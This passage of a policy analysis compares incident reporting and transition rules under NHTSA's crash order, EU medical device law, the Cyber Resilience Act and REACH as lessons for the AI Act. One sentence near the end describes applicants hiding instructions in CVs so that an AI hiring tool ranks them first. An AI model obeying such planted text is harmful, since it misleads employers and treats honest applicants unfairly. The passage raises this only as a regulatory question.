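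The order made the omission punishable. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. In November, it admitted to providing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and entered a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms. If reporting had been voluntary, prosecutors would have found it harder to argue that Cruise had to describe everything its car did after the first impact.

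The fines were small for a company owned by General Motors, but the settlement's reporting duties were more demanding. Every 90 days Cruise had to report to NHTSA how many cars it operated and how many miles they drove in each postcode, along with software updates, known traffic violations and its own safety measurements. NHTSA doesn't routinely collect this information from other companies.

### Crashes without miles

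NHTSA warns on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page, where it publishes the data, that companies don't have to submit the number of vehicles they operate or the distance driven. Suppose one robotaxi company has 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another has 20 in 2 million. The first has two crashes per million miles and the second has ten, but the reports under the order would contain only the crash counts.

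NHTSA argues that it designed the order to give early warning of defects, not to rank companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. It obtained usage data this way when it investigated Tesla's Summon feature, which moves a car through a car park, and found that incidents occurred in a fraction of 1% of "millions of Summon sessions", Electrek reports. But the agency can't use data it gets during an investigation to decide which company to investigate first.

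Operators of driverless fleets can easily count their miles, and the Cruise settlement relied on this, so NHTSA could require them to report mileage without much burden. Makers of Level 2 cars may not know how far their customers drive with the system on. The AI Act's incident reports will also lack a measure of use unless providers report, for example, how many job applications their tools have processed.

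Crash counts for Level 2 cars aren't reliable, because carmakers often don't hear about crashes. Tesla receives data remotely from its cars, while most of the other carmakers NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to contact them. A high number of reports may reflect a company's good data links rather than dangerous software. For this reason, NHTSA declined to compare Tesla with its competitors on report counts alone.

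Tesla misses crashes too. A car can send its data only if there is a mobile connection and its antenna survives, and Tesla receives data mostly for crashes that set off airbags or similar protective devices. NHTSA found that airbags deployed in only 18% of crashes reported to the police in 2021. The order also does not require companies to look for further details after they file a report. A carmaker that invests in better data links will have more crashes to report and look worse in the public figures, which discourages such investment.

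A company can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA sees the full text, but it withholds the marked passages from the public and state governments while it considers the request. Cruise should have described the dragging in the written account, but even if it had, it could have asked NHTSA to withhold that passage from the published data.

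### Requests for less reporting and for more

In 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on continuing the order and received 14, four of them from one person. Most supported an extension but wanted changes. The largest industry group to comment was the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), which had estimated five years earlier that its members held about 99% of the US car and light truck market. It asked for five business days to report serious crashes, instead of five calendar days. NHTSA replied that companies could file before the weekend and add details later, and that it had already abolished the one-day deadline.

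The Alliance also questioned NHTSA's estimate of the burden, as did the Texas Department of Transportation. NHTSA estimated about two hours per report and 19,208 hours a year across the industry, roughly the working time of ten people. It conceded that complicated crashes take longer but said many reports are simple. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the burden would be small for companies of this size.

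Other commenters objected to the broad definitions of "crash" and "notice", and one wanted NHTSA to exempt Level 2 systems. The agency kept the definitions because they limit the need for companies to make subjective judgements. It kept requiring Level 2 reports because they had informed "numerous" investigations, a claim that the Tesla cases support.

Some wanted more reporting. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory incident reports essential to oversight. Other proposals were to require data on mileage and near misses, and to check companies' reports independently. NHTSA rejected all three, mostly because of the extra burden. It argued that checks would delay reports that should arrive while the evidence is fresh, and that it already compares submitted reports with police reports, news stories and complaints. The risk of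 delay is a good reason not to verify reports before companies send them, but it doesn't rule out checking a sample afterwards. Such checks might have caught the four other reports that Cruise had to amend after the dragging case.

### A standard still at the planning stage

Crash reports also miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a collision, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance without touching it. In July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told self-driving car companies to fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Cars belonging to Waymo, the leading US robotaxi operator, also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses without crashing.

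NHTSA now wants to test this kind of behaviour directly. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Morrison describes a plan to define the driving skills that automated cars need and how to test them. He aims to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The Office of Management and Budget's federal rulemaking agenda listed only a first request for comments, planned for October 2026, and stated that there was still "no uniform approach" to assessing these vehicles.

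The agency's more advanced proposals adapt old equipment rules to cars without drivers. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, describes an October proposal on lighting. Neither proposal would set a minimum level of driving skill.

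The reporting order could expire before the driving standard is ready. It runs for three years from April 2025, so it ends about nine months before Morrison's target. NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation but hasn't done so yet. The budget office's last approval of the data collection ran for three years from March 2023, and in May 2026 NHTSA was asking for its "reinstatement". Under federal paperwork law, nobody has to answer an agency's data request if it lacks a valid approval, so a company that wanted to withhold a report that spring might have had a legal excuse. Companies evidently kept filing, since the published data continue to 15 May.

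## Medical devices and connected products in the EU: reporting duties for products already on sale

Two EU product laws exempt older products from new design requirements, as the AI Act does, but still apply reporting duties to them. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, manufacturers can sell many devices approved under earlier rules until the end of 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, they must monitor those devices and report serious incidents under the new rules. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers software and connected hardware such as routers and baby monitors. Its reporting duties began in September 2026, 15 months before its design requirements, and apply to products of any age.

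### Old certificates under new reporting rules

For all but the lowest-risk medical devices, a manufacturer in the EU needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products before sale. Until 2021 notified bodies issued these certificates under directives from the early 1990s. Lawmakers replaced the directives after scandals such as a French company's use of industrial silicone in breast implants. The new regulation requires stronger clinical evidence and holds notified bodies to stricter standards, so devices with old certificates need a new assessment.

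The regulation was due to apply from 26 May 2020. That April, early in the pandemic, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on medical devices* (2020) moved the date to 26 May 2021. Lawmakers left the end of the transition at 26 May 2024, so manufacturers had three years instead of four to replace their old certificates. But notified bodies could issue certificates under the old directives for another year, so more devices could use the transition.

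Under the transition rules in Article 120, a manufacturer with a valid old certificate can keep selling the device, including newly made units, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design or intended purpose. MDCG (2024), guidance from a group of national representatives chaired by the Commission, uses the term "legacy devices" for products sold on this basis. It deals separately with units already on the market before May 2021.

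Legacy devices are exempt from the new design and clinical requirements, but not from the rest of the regulation. According to Mondaq, new rules replace the old ones for these devices on monitoring after sale, incident reporting (known as vigilance), inspections by authorities, and registration of devices and companies. Johner Institute, a consultancy, says the monitoring and incident reporting rules started applying on 26 May 2021.

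Suppose a company has sold software since 2020 that marks suspected tumours on X-ray images. A hospital buys a new scanner, the software begins to miss tumours, and a patient starts treatment months late. The manufacturer must report this within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within ten if the patient has died or her health has seriously and unexpectedly worsened. The limit is two days if there is a serious threat to public health. Article 73 of the AI Act sets similar limits, but the manufacturer must meet the medical device limits even though it designed the software before the medical device regulation applied.

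Manufacturers of medium- and high-risk devices must also write periodic safety reports that include sales volumes, an estimate of how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. An authority can therefore tell whether 50 incidents came from a thousand patients or a million, which NHTSA can't do from its crash reports alone.

The rules on inspections let the authority act on this information. If it finds that a legacy device poses an unacceptable risk, it can require the manufacturer to correct the device or take it off the market. It doesn't have to show that the device breaks the new design rules, which don't apply yet.

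These reporting duties do not replace the postponed assessment. A notified body might have asked in advance whether the manufacturer had tested the X-ray software on images from different scanners. The reporting rules reveal a gap in that testing only after a patient has been harmed and a doctor notices that the software, rather than the disease, caused the delay. For an implant that wears out after ten years, the first useful reports may come after thousands of patients have received one.

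### The conditional extension of 2023

Three years were not enough to certify existing devices under the new regulation. By October 2022, notified bodies had received about 8,100 applications for certificates and issued about 2,000, while more than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. Portolano Cavallo (2023), an Italian law firm, notes that certification would have taken until December 2027 at the existing pace. Only 36 notified bodies were authorised to certify devices under the regulation in early 2023, although another 26 had applied.

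Many manufacturers, especially smaller companies, were also not ready to demonstrate compliance, according to the recitals that EU Monitor reproduces. The recitals add that health professionals had warned of imminent shortages. The prospect of shortages made the delay harder to resist than the one for high-risk AI. A hospital can review job applications without an AI hiring tool, but it may have no alternative to a particular heart catheter for children.

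Lawmakers acted quickly after the Commission made its proposal in January 2023. ACRP's *EU Adopts New Approach to Medical Device Regulation Deadlines* (2023), written for clinical research professionals, reports that Parliament adopted the text on 16 February and the Council on 7 March, and that it appeared in the Official Journal on 20 March. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and (EU) 2017/746* (2023) makes the extension depend on conditions tied to fixed dates.

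| Date | What the manufacturer needs in order to keep selling |
|---|---|
| Throughout | A device that still meets the old directive, has not changed significantly and poses no unacceptable risk |
| 26 May 2024 | A quality management system that meets the new regulation, and a formal application to a notified body |
| 26 September 2024 | A signed agreement with the notified body |
| 31 December 2027 | A new certificate for Class III devices (the highest risk) and most Class IIb implants |
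| 31 December 2028 | A new certificate for the other devices that the extension covers |

The last group includes devices that manufacturers could certify themselves under the old directives but that now need a notified body. Diagnostic software is a common example. If the manufacturer of the X-ray software signed its declaration of conformity before 26 May 2021 and met the conditions in 2024, it can sell the software without outside approval of the design until the end of 2028, more than eight years after the regulation was first supposed to apply.

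The conditions make this long wait easier to defend. A manufacturer that did nothing lost its right to sell in May 2024, so companies could not just wait and hope for another extension. By September 2024 every remaining manufacturer had a contract with a notified body, so authorities could tell which companies were working towards compliance. The quality management system is a substantive obligation, but a manufacturer can introduce it without redesigning the product because it covers how the company handles complaints, suppliers and design changes.

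The EU could have attached similar conditions to the AI Act's cut-off rule. For example, it could have let providers of older hiring tools keep their exemption only if they set up a quality management system by a set date. The one harmonised standard ready by October 2026 covers quality management systems. Requiring providers to sign up with a notified body would have made less sense, because most providers of hiring tools assess their own products under the AI Act.

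Manufacturers that had already paid for new certificates had some reason to feel cheated, since slower competitors could keep selling under old ones. Lawmakers also removed the "sell-off" date, after which distributors would have had to stop supplying stock that manufacturers had placed on the market in time. This saved hospitals and distributors from throwing away usable devices, but it also lets distributors supply legacy devices long after 2028.

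In a question-and-answer sheet reprinted by EUbusiness, the Commission stressed that it was not postponing the regulation and that the amendment did "not change any requirements" in substance. It made a similar claim about its AI Act proposal in 2025. The claim is more convincing for medical devices because the extension has an end date and authorities kept their powers over the devices it covers.

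The end date is less certain to hold. Tests on blood and tissue samples have their own regulation, and lawmakers extended its transition period in January 2022 and again in 2024. The Dutch health inspectorate IGJ now lists deadlines for these tests as late as December 2029.

### EUDAMED, the database that came six years late

Lawmakers wanted manufacturers to register devices and report incidents in a single European database called EUDAMED. It has six modules, for companies, devices, certificates, incidents, clinical studies and inspections. The Commission was supposed to have it working by spring 2020, before the rules were originally due to apply. The first modules became mandatory in May 2026.

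The regulation allowed for the database being late. Duties that depended on EUDAMED would start only some months after the Commission published a notice confirming that the database worked, and the older national arrangements would continue until then. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes the result as a mixture of transitional solutions, optional use of individual modules and tolerated national reporting channels. It says this has caused legal uncertainty, parallel structures and a "significant additional administrative burden" on companies.

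Incident reporting kept working fairly well during the delay. National authorities had collected reports for decades under the old directives, and manufacturers could keep sending them forms. But if the X-ray software failed in Denmark and in Portugal, the two reports went through separate national channels, and neither authority could look up the other's case in a shared database. Each had to rely on colleagues abroad to pass on what they knew. A manufacturer that sold in many countries had the most complete view of its own incidents.

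Registration did worse than incident reporting because it depended much more on the shared database, EUDAMED. A national list of manufacturers can't show every country where a device is sold, and voluntary entries in EUDAMED covered only the companies that chose to make them.

Part of the delay came from a legal rule that use of the database could become mandatory only when all of it worked. Problems with the module for clinical studies could therefore hold up the register of devices. Lawmakers dropped this rule in 2024 through Regulation 2024/1860, a change that the certification body TÜV NORD describes as a "module‑by‑module" roll-out. The Commission confirmed in November 2025 that four modules worked, and companies got six months to prepare.

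BASG's *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025), an announcement by the Austrian regulator, lists the modules that became mandatory on 28 May 2026:

- registration of companies
- registration of devices and their identification numbers
- notified bodies and the certificates they issue
- market surveillance, which only authorities can use

The Eudamed modules for incidents and clinical studies were not ready, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU triggers mandatory Eudamed use for diagnostics and medtech from May 2026* (2025). Manufacturers were therefore still sending incident reports through national channels five years after the new reporting duties began.

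Manufacturers had a little longer to register legacy devices. DNV's *EUDAMED mandatory use*, a guide from another certification body, gives 28 November 2026 as the final date. A manufacturer that stopped selling a legacy device in 2023 may never have to register it, though patients may still have it implanted. An authority investigating such a device will have to trace it through older national lists, hospital records or the manufacturer.

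A similar delay to the AI Act's database would do more harm, because the EU has no older national registers of hiring tools to fall back on. Lawmakers could name a fallback in advance, such as a standard form that providers email to a national authority. They could also open the simplest part of the database first, since a list of names, products and launch dates doesn't need the functions that delayed EUDAMED.

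### The Cyber Resilience Act starts with reports

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", which the law firm McCann FitzGerald describes in *Cyber Resilience Act* as hardware and software that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to design these products securely, ship them without known exploitable weaknesses and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

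Lawmakers set the stages in advance in Article 71 of the European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). The rules on notified bodies started on 11 June 2026, 18 months before manufacturers will need certificates from them. This should make a queue like the one for medical devices less likely. The reporting duties in Article 14 followed on 11 September 2026.

Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the product's security. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A severe incident occurs, for example, if attackers break into the manufacturer's update server and use it to spread malicious code.

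| Step | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification with a first assessment | 72 hours after it becomes aware | 72 hours after it becomes aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | One month after the fuller notification |

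If a manufacturer of baby monitors learns at nine on Monday morning that strangers are using a flaw in them to watch children, it must send a warning by nine on Tuesday that names the countries where it knows the monitor is on sale. By nine on Thursday, it must describe the flaw in general terms and explain what it and its customers can do about it. Once it releases an update, it has 14 days to report how serious the attack was and, if it knows, who was behind it.

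Splitting the report this way lets a manufacturer send the authorities a very short warning within 24 hours, before it understands the attack, and investigate before the harder questions are due. An incident counts as severe if it is even "capable of" compromising important data or functions, so the manufacturer must report some attacks that have not yet harmed anyone. Under California's SB 53, an AI developer would rarely have to report such an event.

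The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. That CSIRT passes it on to the other countries where the product is available. CSIRTs must give market surveillance authorities the information they need for enforcement. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and if it is slow to do so, the CSIRT can warn users itself.

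A collection of reports about unrepaired weaknesses is a tempting target for attackers. The response team can therefore delay passing on a report for good security reasons, for example while researchers and the manufacturer coordinate disclosure. In the most sensitive cases, even ENISA initially receives only the manufacturer's general description, though ENISA can recommend wider circulation if it sees a risk to the whole EU market. Withholding a report reduces the danger of a leak, but a country whose response team doesn't receive it can't protect its hospitals in the meantime.

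### A doorbell from 2019

Article 69 exempts products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 from the act's requirements unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. But under Article 69(3), the reporting duties in Article 14 apply to all products within the act's scope, however old.

A company that sold a connected doorbell in 2019 doesn't have to redesign it. But if the company discovers in 2027 that burglars are exploiting a flaw in the doorbell, it has 24 hours to send a warning. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that this duty continues after the company stops supporting the product. The company doesn't have to search its old catalogue for problems, because the duty depends on what it knows. It also doesn't have to report attacks it knew about before 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission. If it learns of an attack after that date, it must report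 it, even if it had known of the underlying flaw for years.

The duty covers only what a manufacturer knows about, which keeps the burden low and is probably why lawmakers could extend it to old products so easily. But it also rewards companies for not looking, since a manufacturer that monitors its old doorbells will find attacks and have to report them, while one that ignores customers' emails may be able to say it was never aware. NHTSA has the same problem with carmakers whose cars send back little data.

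The act gives the authorities less power over the doorbell than the medical device rules give them over the X-ray software. The doorbell is exempt from the duty to repair weaknesses, so its manufacturer could report the flaw, tell customers to unplug the device and never release an update. Other laws, such as those on product safety or data protection, might help in a particular case, but otherwise the report mostly serves to warn people.

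Even so, both laws treat older products more strictly than the AI Act does. The medical device rules exempt them only until a fixed date and keep monitoring, reporting and inspections in place. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts them indefinitely but still requires reports. Article 111(2) of the AI Act, read literally, indefinitely exempts an unchanged hiring tool sold to private employers, including from incident reporting.

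### Reporting before the fines

Article 71 brings forward only Article 14 and the chapter on notified bodies, not Article 64, which contains the fines, or the chapter on market surveillance. The law firm Faegre Drinker puts the maximum fine for breaches of the reporting duty at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with no fine for small companies that miss the 24-hour deadline. On a literal reading, authorities can't impose any of these fines for a failure to report before 11 December 2027. National law may provide some enforcement, but for 15 months the duty looks a lot like South Korea's AI rules, which bind companies while most enforcement is delayed.

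Another awkward result of the literal reading is that Article 17 doesn't start early either. The article states that reporting an event does not in itself increase a company's liability. This protection would encourage companies to report doubtful cases, and it would be most useful at the start, when they are unsure what the authorities expect.

The Cyber Resilience Act defines "manufacturer" and "actively exploited vulnerability" in Article 3, which, under Article 71, also does not apply until December 2027. The Commission has argued that the AI Act's incident reporting duty has no effect while the definition of a high-risk system is postponed. Applied strictly to the Cyber Resilience Act, that argument would leave the reporting duty in Article 14 without effect too. The Commission and ENISA nevertheless treat Article 14 as binding, and they are probably right, because lawmakers specifically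 gave it its own start date. A court would be reluctant to conclude that this date has no effect. Lawmakers who want an AI reporting duty to start early could avoid the argument by adding the definitions to the list of provisions that apply early.

### The first weeks of the platform

Companies had little time to prepare once the details were available. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates the Commission's guidance to 27 July 2026, about six weeks before the duties began. The guidance is over 80 pages long and isn't binding. *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live*, a page on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, notes that the reporting platform was still closed on 29 June. A later update from the site reports that ENISA published the address on 10 September and opened the platform on schedule the next day.

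ENISA managed this partly by leaving out features. Markovic (2026) reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the first version is only in English and has no interface for companies' software to submit reports, so employees have to type them into a web form. The platform doesn't yet accept voluntary reports, such as those about near misses. If a company picks the wrong country's response team, that team may invalidate the report, and the company then has to send it to the right one, which can make the 24-hour deadline harder to meet.

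National teams check whether the person filing a report represents the manufacturer, but ENISA made reporting easier by letting that person submit up to 20 reports before the check becomes compulsory. A company that has never used the platform can therefore register and file a warning on the day it discovers an attack. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page also records an upgrade on 20 October that changed how companies invite additional staff.

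A working platform doesn't help if manufacturers have never heard of the duty. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the act, up from the year before. Greenbone sells security software to companies worried about such deadlines, but the survey came from open-source organisations. If the figure is roughly right for smaller manufacturers, the first year's reports will come mainly from large companies with security departments, and a low count will be weak evidence of how often attacks happen.

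It may take some time to find out whether companies are using the reporting system. ENISA must report on trends every two years, with the first report due by September 2028. The Commission has until 11 September 2028 to evaluate the platform, including whether response teams hold reports back too often. By then the design requirements will have applied for nine months. Lawmakers could have asked for a short public count of reports after the first six months, which would have shown sooner whether companies were reporting.

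Compared with EUDAMED, ENISA's platform is still a success. It has one function, which worked at launch, and ENISA left additional features for later. Reporting could also start without technical standards. TechInformed reported before the launch that the Commission didn't expect the first standards for the act until the third quarter of 2026.

### When AI software counts as a connected product

The act has no special category for AI. A phone chatbot app, an installed AI coding tool and a toy with a built-in voice assistant are all products with digital elements if a company sells them in the EU. The act also covers processing on a remote server if the manufacturer designed it, or had it designed, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. So if a company runs its own language model for its chatbot app, the model's server is part of the product.

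Software that customers use only through a website usually falls outside the act. Recital 12 refers to a separate cybersecurity directive for cloud services, including software offered as a service. The act also excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. If a small company builds its app on another firm's model, the app is covered but the other firm's server probably isn't. The X-ray software is also outside the act, but because medical devices have their own EU rules.

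Whether the act covers a hiring tool depends on how the provider delivers it. A CV-ranking tool installed on the employer's own computers is a product with digital elements, while one used through the provider's website is normally a cloud service, even though the two versions may rank applicants identically. Many providers now deliver AI software through a website, so much of it will fall outside the act.

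The Cyber Resilience Act also concerns security rather than fairness or accuracy. Suppose applicants discover that hidden instructions in a CV make the installed tool rank them first. The provider might have to report this as an exploited vulnerability, though it could argue that an applicant who manipulates a ranking isn't a "malicious actor". If the tool ranks women below equally qualified men and nobody has tampered with it, the act doesn't require the provider to report it.

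## Chemicals in the EU: registration as the price of extra time

A provider doesn't have to file anything to qualify for the AI Act's exemption for older hiring tools. REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals law, gave companies already selling a substance almost ten years to comply with its main duty, but only if they sent the authorities a short form by 1 December 2008.

The main duty is full registration. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). According to the European Commission's 2013 review of the law, the company must submit a technical dossier on the substance's physical properties, toxicity to people and the environment, uses and safe handling. From ten tonnes a year, it must also assess the risks and write a safety report. Under Article 5, headed "No data, no market", a company may not make or sell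 the substance in the EU without a registration (consolidated text of the law's title *Registration of Substances*, 2020).

### What companies had to file

Companies could not have registered everything at once. The Commission had concluded that safety information was lacking for 99% of the chemicals on the EU market by volume. Article 23 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) therefore spread the registration of existing substances over three deadlines. These were mainly substances that had been on the market since before 1981, when stricter approval rules began.

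| Last day to register | Yearly amount per company |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more |
| 30 November 2010 | 100 tonnes or more, if classified as very toxic to aquatic life with possible long-term effects |
| 30 November 2010 | 1 tonne or more, if classified as carcinogenic, mutagenic (damaging to genes) or toxic to reproduction |
| 31 May 2013 | 100 tonnes or more |
| 31 May 2018 | 1 tonne or more |

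To use these dates, a company had to "pre-register" each substance between 1 June and 1 December 2008. The law's chapter *Rules for phase-in-substances* (2018) lists what the form contained:

- the name of the substance and any standard identity numbers
- the company's name, address and contact person
- the deadline by which the company expected to register, and the tonnage band
- the names of similar substances whose existing data might help to assess this one

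Pre-registration took only the staff time needed to identify the substances and enter them in ECHA's system, with no fee or test results required. A company that first made or imported an existing substance after December 2008 could still pre-register within six months, as long as at least a year remained before its registration deadline.

Suppose a company was selling 50 tonnes of an industrial solvent a year in 2008. If it pre-registered, it had until 31 May 2018 to complete a full registration and could keep selling the solvent in the meantime. If the EU had already classified the solvent as carcinogenic, the deadline was 30 November 2010.

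If the company missed the December 2008 deadline, it had to stop until it had submitted a full dossier and paid the registration fee, as ECHA warned in *Companies submitted over 2 million pre-registrations by the deadline* (2008). Before registering, it also had to ask ECHA whether anyone else had already registered the substance (Article 26, as reproduced on REACHonline). ECHA received only 227 full registrations in 2008 and 2009 combined, so the company would probably have had nobody to share the cost of the data with.

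Some companies apparently missed the pre-registration date. Shortly before the 2010 deadline, ECHA received a sudden wave of inquiries about substances that the senders had not pre-registered. It suspected that some senders wrongly believed an inquiry would make up for not having pre-registered.

A weakness in the order of the deadlines was that small quantities got the early date only if the EU already knew of a serious hazard. If the solvent caused cancer but nobody had tested it properly, the company could still wait until 2018. Workers could have handled it for almost a decade without a full safety file, and the pre-registration would not have protected them.

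### An inflated list

The Commission and ECHA expected 180,000 to 200,000 pre-registrations. According to Annys's *REACH implementation status report* (2008), they assumed about 30,000 substances with an average of five manufacturers or importers each. That gives 150,000, so they seem to have added a margin. The outcome was different, as ECHA's *List of pre-registered substances published* (2008) and *General Report 2018* (2019) show.

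| | Expected | Pre-registered in 2008 | Fully registered by the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings | 180,000–200,000 | About 2.75 million | 93,376 |
| Substances | About 30,000 | About 150,000 | 22,059 |

About 65,000 companies pre-registered and about 13,000 eventually registered. The last column probably includes some new substances, which had no transition period, so companies registered at most about 15% of the substances on the list. The original guess of 30,000 was a better estimate of the number of substances on the market than the list was.

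Some of this excess was sensible. Filing was free and forgetting a substance could stop its sale, so a company in doubt was better off filing. For example, many companies didn't know whether they had to register recycled or re-imported substances, and ECHA (2008) advised them to pre-register these if they were unsure. Several companies in the same supply chain also pre-registered the same substance as a precaution. In *Chemical Industry achieved successful pre-registration*, the industry association Cefic complained that late uncertainty about the rules on such duplicates had caused anxiety.

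Bulk filing was harder to justify. ECHA (2008) reported in September that two companies had pre-registered the EU's entire inventory of substances. The official inventories contained about 105,000 entries, so the two probably accounted for more than half of the 352,641 filings ECHA had received by then. ECHA asked companies to file only for substances they intended to register, and began requiring approval for any company to file for more than 10,000. Even so, by the deadline several companies had filed for every existing substance, and the published list covered the whole inventory.

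ECHA also had to screen about 45,000 items that were not in the inventories. It merged synonyms, deleted filings from companies outside Europe and removed entries that were obviously not substances, such as "shoes". An updated list still contained around 143,000 substances, according to European Rubber Journal's *ECHA updates list of pre-registered substances*.

### What the noise cost

The list was supposed to help companies that buy chemicals. A paint maker that couldn't find one of its ingredients on the list could notify ECHA, which would publish the ingredient's name so that a potential supplier could come forward. Once the list contained every existing substance, the paint maker could no longer tell whether any supplier planned to register the ingredient. In October, ECHA (2008) published an intermediate list of almost 40,000 substances. That list was probably more useful to buyers,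 because ECHA left out the two whole-inventory filings.

The noise caused another problem at the last deadline, in 2018. Food Packaging Forum reports that ECHA had at one point predicted registrations for 25,000 new substances, but only 6,824 were registered. Marko Susnik of UEAPME, a small-business association, found it hard to believe that the market had changed so much and worried that some companies had simply not registered. ECHA and Cefic replied that the original market estimate was more than 15 years old.

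An accurate list could have helped settle this. Inspectors could have asked the companies that had pre-registered a substance but never registered it whether they had stopped selling it. But some 50,000 companies had pre-registered without registering anything, and many had probably never intended to. Their contact details were also ten years old. ECHA's *Report on the Operation of REACH and CLP 2016* (2016) mentions that when the German helpdesk emailed about 5,900 of these companies in 2015, more than 10% of the messages bounced.

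So the objection that a cheap filing produces noise is largely correct, but the remedy need not be an expensive one. The average company made about 42 pre-registrations. A fee of €20 for each would have cost it about €850, and a company that filed for the whole inventory more than €2 million. Requiring companies to confirm each year that they still sold each substance would also have removed abandoned entries and kept contact details current. REACH had no such check, and according to Guichet.lu's *Registering a chemical substance (REACH)*, the old pre-registrations lost their effect only on 1 January 2020.

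### Finding the other companies

Even the inflated list could put companies with the same substance in touch. Everyone who had pre-registered a substance joined a forum for it, and members had to ask there for existing studies before doing new tests. If a suitable study on vertebrate animals existed, they had to use it and share its cost. If no study existed, one member carried it out for everyone. Eight companies selling the same solvent would therefore have shared the cost of one study instead of paying for eight.

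Most groups were small enough for this to work. ECHA's *The Operation of the REACH and CLP Regulations* (2011) reported that 69.5% of the pre-registered substances had fewer than ten companies each, although 438 had more than 500. Communication was often slow, and in some forums it broke down. Many members never answered, and some people volunteered as coordinators just so they could sell their services to the others. ECHA pointed out that a company that had filed for the entire inventory would need one person working for about a year to spend one minute on each substance.

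In its 2016 report ECHA nevertheless judged that data sharing had reduced costs and avoided unnecessary animal tests. It had received 46 disputes, equal to less than 1% of joint submissions. ECHA conceded that it could not tell whether the low number meant companies were cooperating well or just not using the dispute procedure.

### Late files with gaps

The full registrations were often incomplete. In 2011, ECHA asked for more information after 134 of the 146 checks it completed, according to *ECHA Publishes the Evaluation Report 2011*. In 2018, it found gaps in the data on long-term effects in more than three quarters of its almost 200 checks on substances of potential concern. Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) reports 208 requests for more data from 214 checks.

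These figures probably exaggerate the problem, since in recent years ECHA has targeted its checks at the substances that worry it most. But in a broader automated screening, only 37% of about 4,500 dossiers passed the test of hazard data in 2015, compared with 28% in 2010. In June 2026 ECHA still named data quality and late updates as obstacles, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026).

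Up to ten years of extra time evidently did not guarantee good data, and an early form with no safety information could hardly have guaranteed it either. ECHA can demand the missing data because it knows which companies sell each substance. In 2025 it judged 70% of the replies to its requests sufficient and urged national authorities to act on the rest.

### A reason to file before anyone inspects

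Under REACH, a company already selling a substance had to file an entry to keep selling it legally, and customers worried about their supplies had a reason to ask for proof. These incentives worked before there was much inspection, whereas a company that stays off an ordinary register saves itself some trouble until an inspector finds it. *Report on REACH Regulation enforcement efforts* (Lexgo, 2012) describes a coordinated inspection project whose report covers May 2010 to April 2011, a period that began more than a year after filing closed. Small companies could evidently cope with the form, since 82% of the companies that pre-registered described themselves as small or medium-sized.

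The incentive is weaker for companies that don't expect anyone to enforce the main duty. An importer prepared to ignore "No data, no market" won't care about losing a transition period. In a targeted EU-wide check of imports, inspectors found that one in three substances in mixtures lacked a registration, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026).

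Pre-registration was much less demanding than the conditions the EU later set for older medical devices, but it still led tens of thousands of companies to identify themselves.

### An AI registry without an inventory

Lawmakers could attach the same condition to the AI Act's cut-off rule. A provider that launched a hiring tool in March 2027 would keep its exemption only if it registered the tool, with its version number and launch date, by 2 December 2027. An authority that found an unregistered tool in 2029 could demand full compliance, regardless of when the provider said it was first sold.

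There is no inventory of AI systems that an authority could check the entries against. This would help in one way, because a company couldn't copy 105,000 hiring tools from an official list and file for all of them. Grouping companies by product would also be less useful than it is for chemicals, since dozens of companies may make the same solvent but a hiring tool usually has one provider. Asking which language model each tool is built on would be more useful. If an authority discovered that one model ranked women unfairly, it could then find the other tools that use it.

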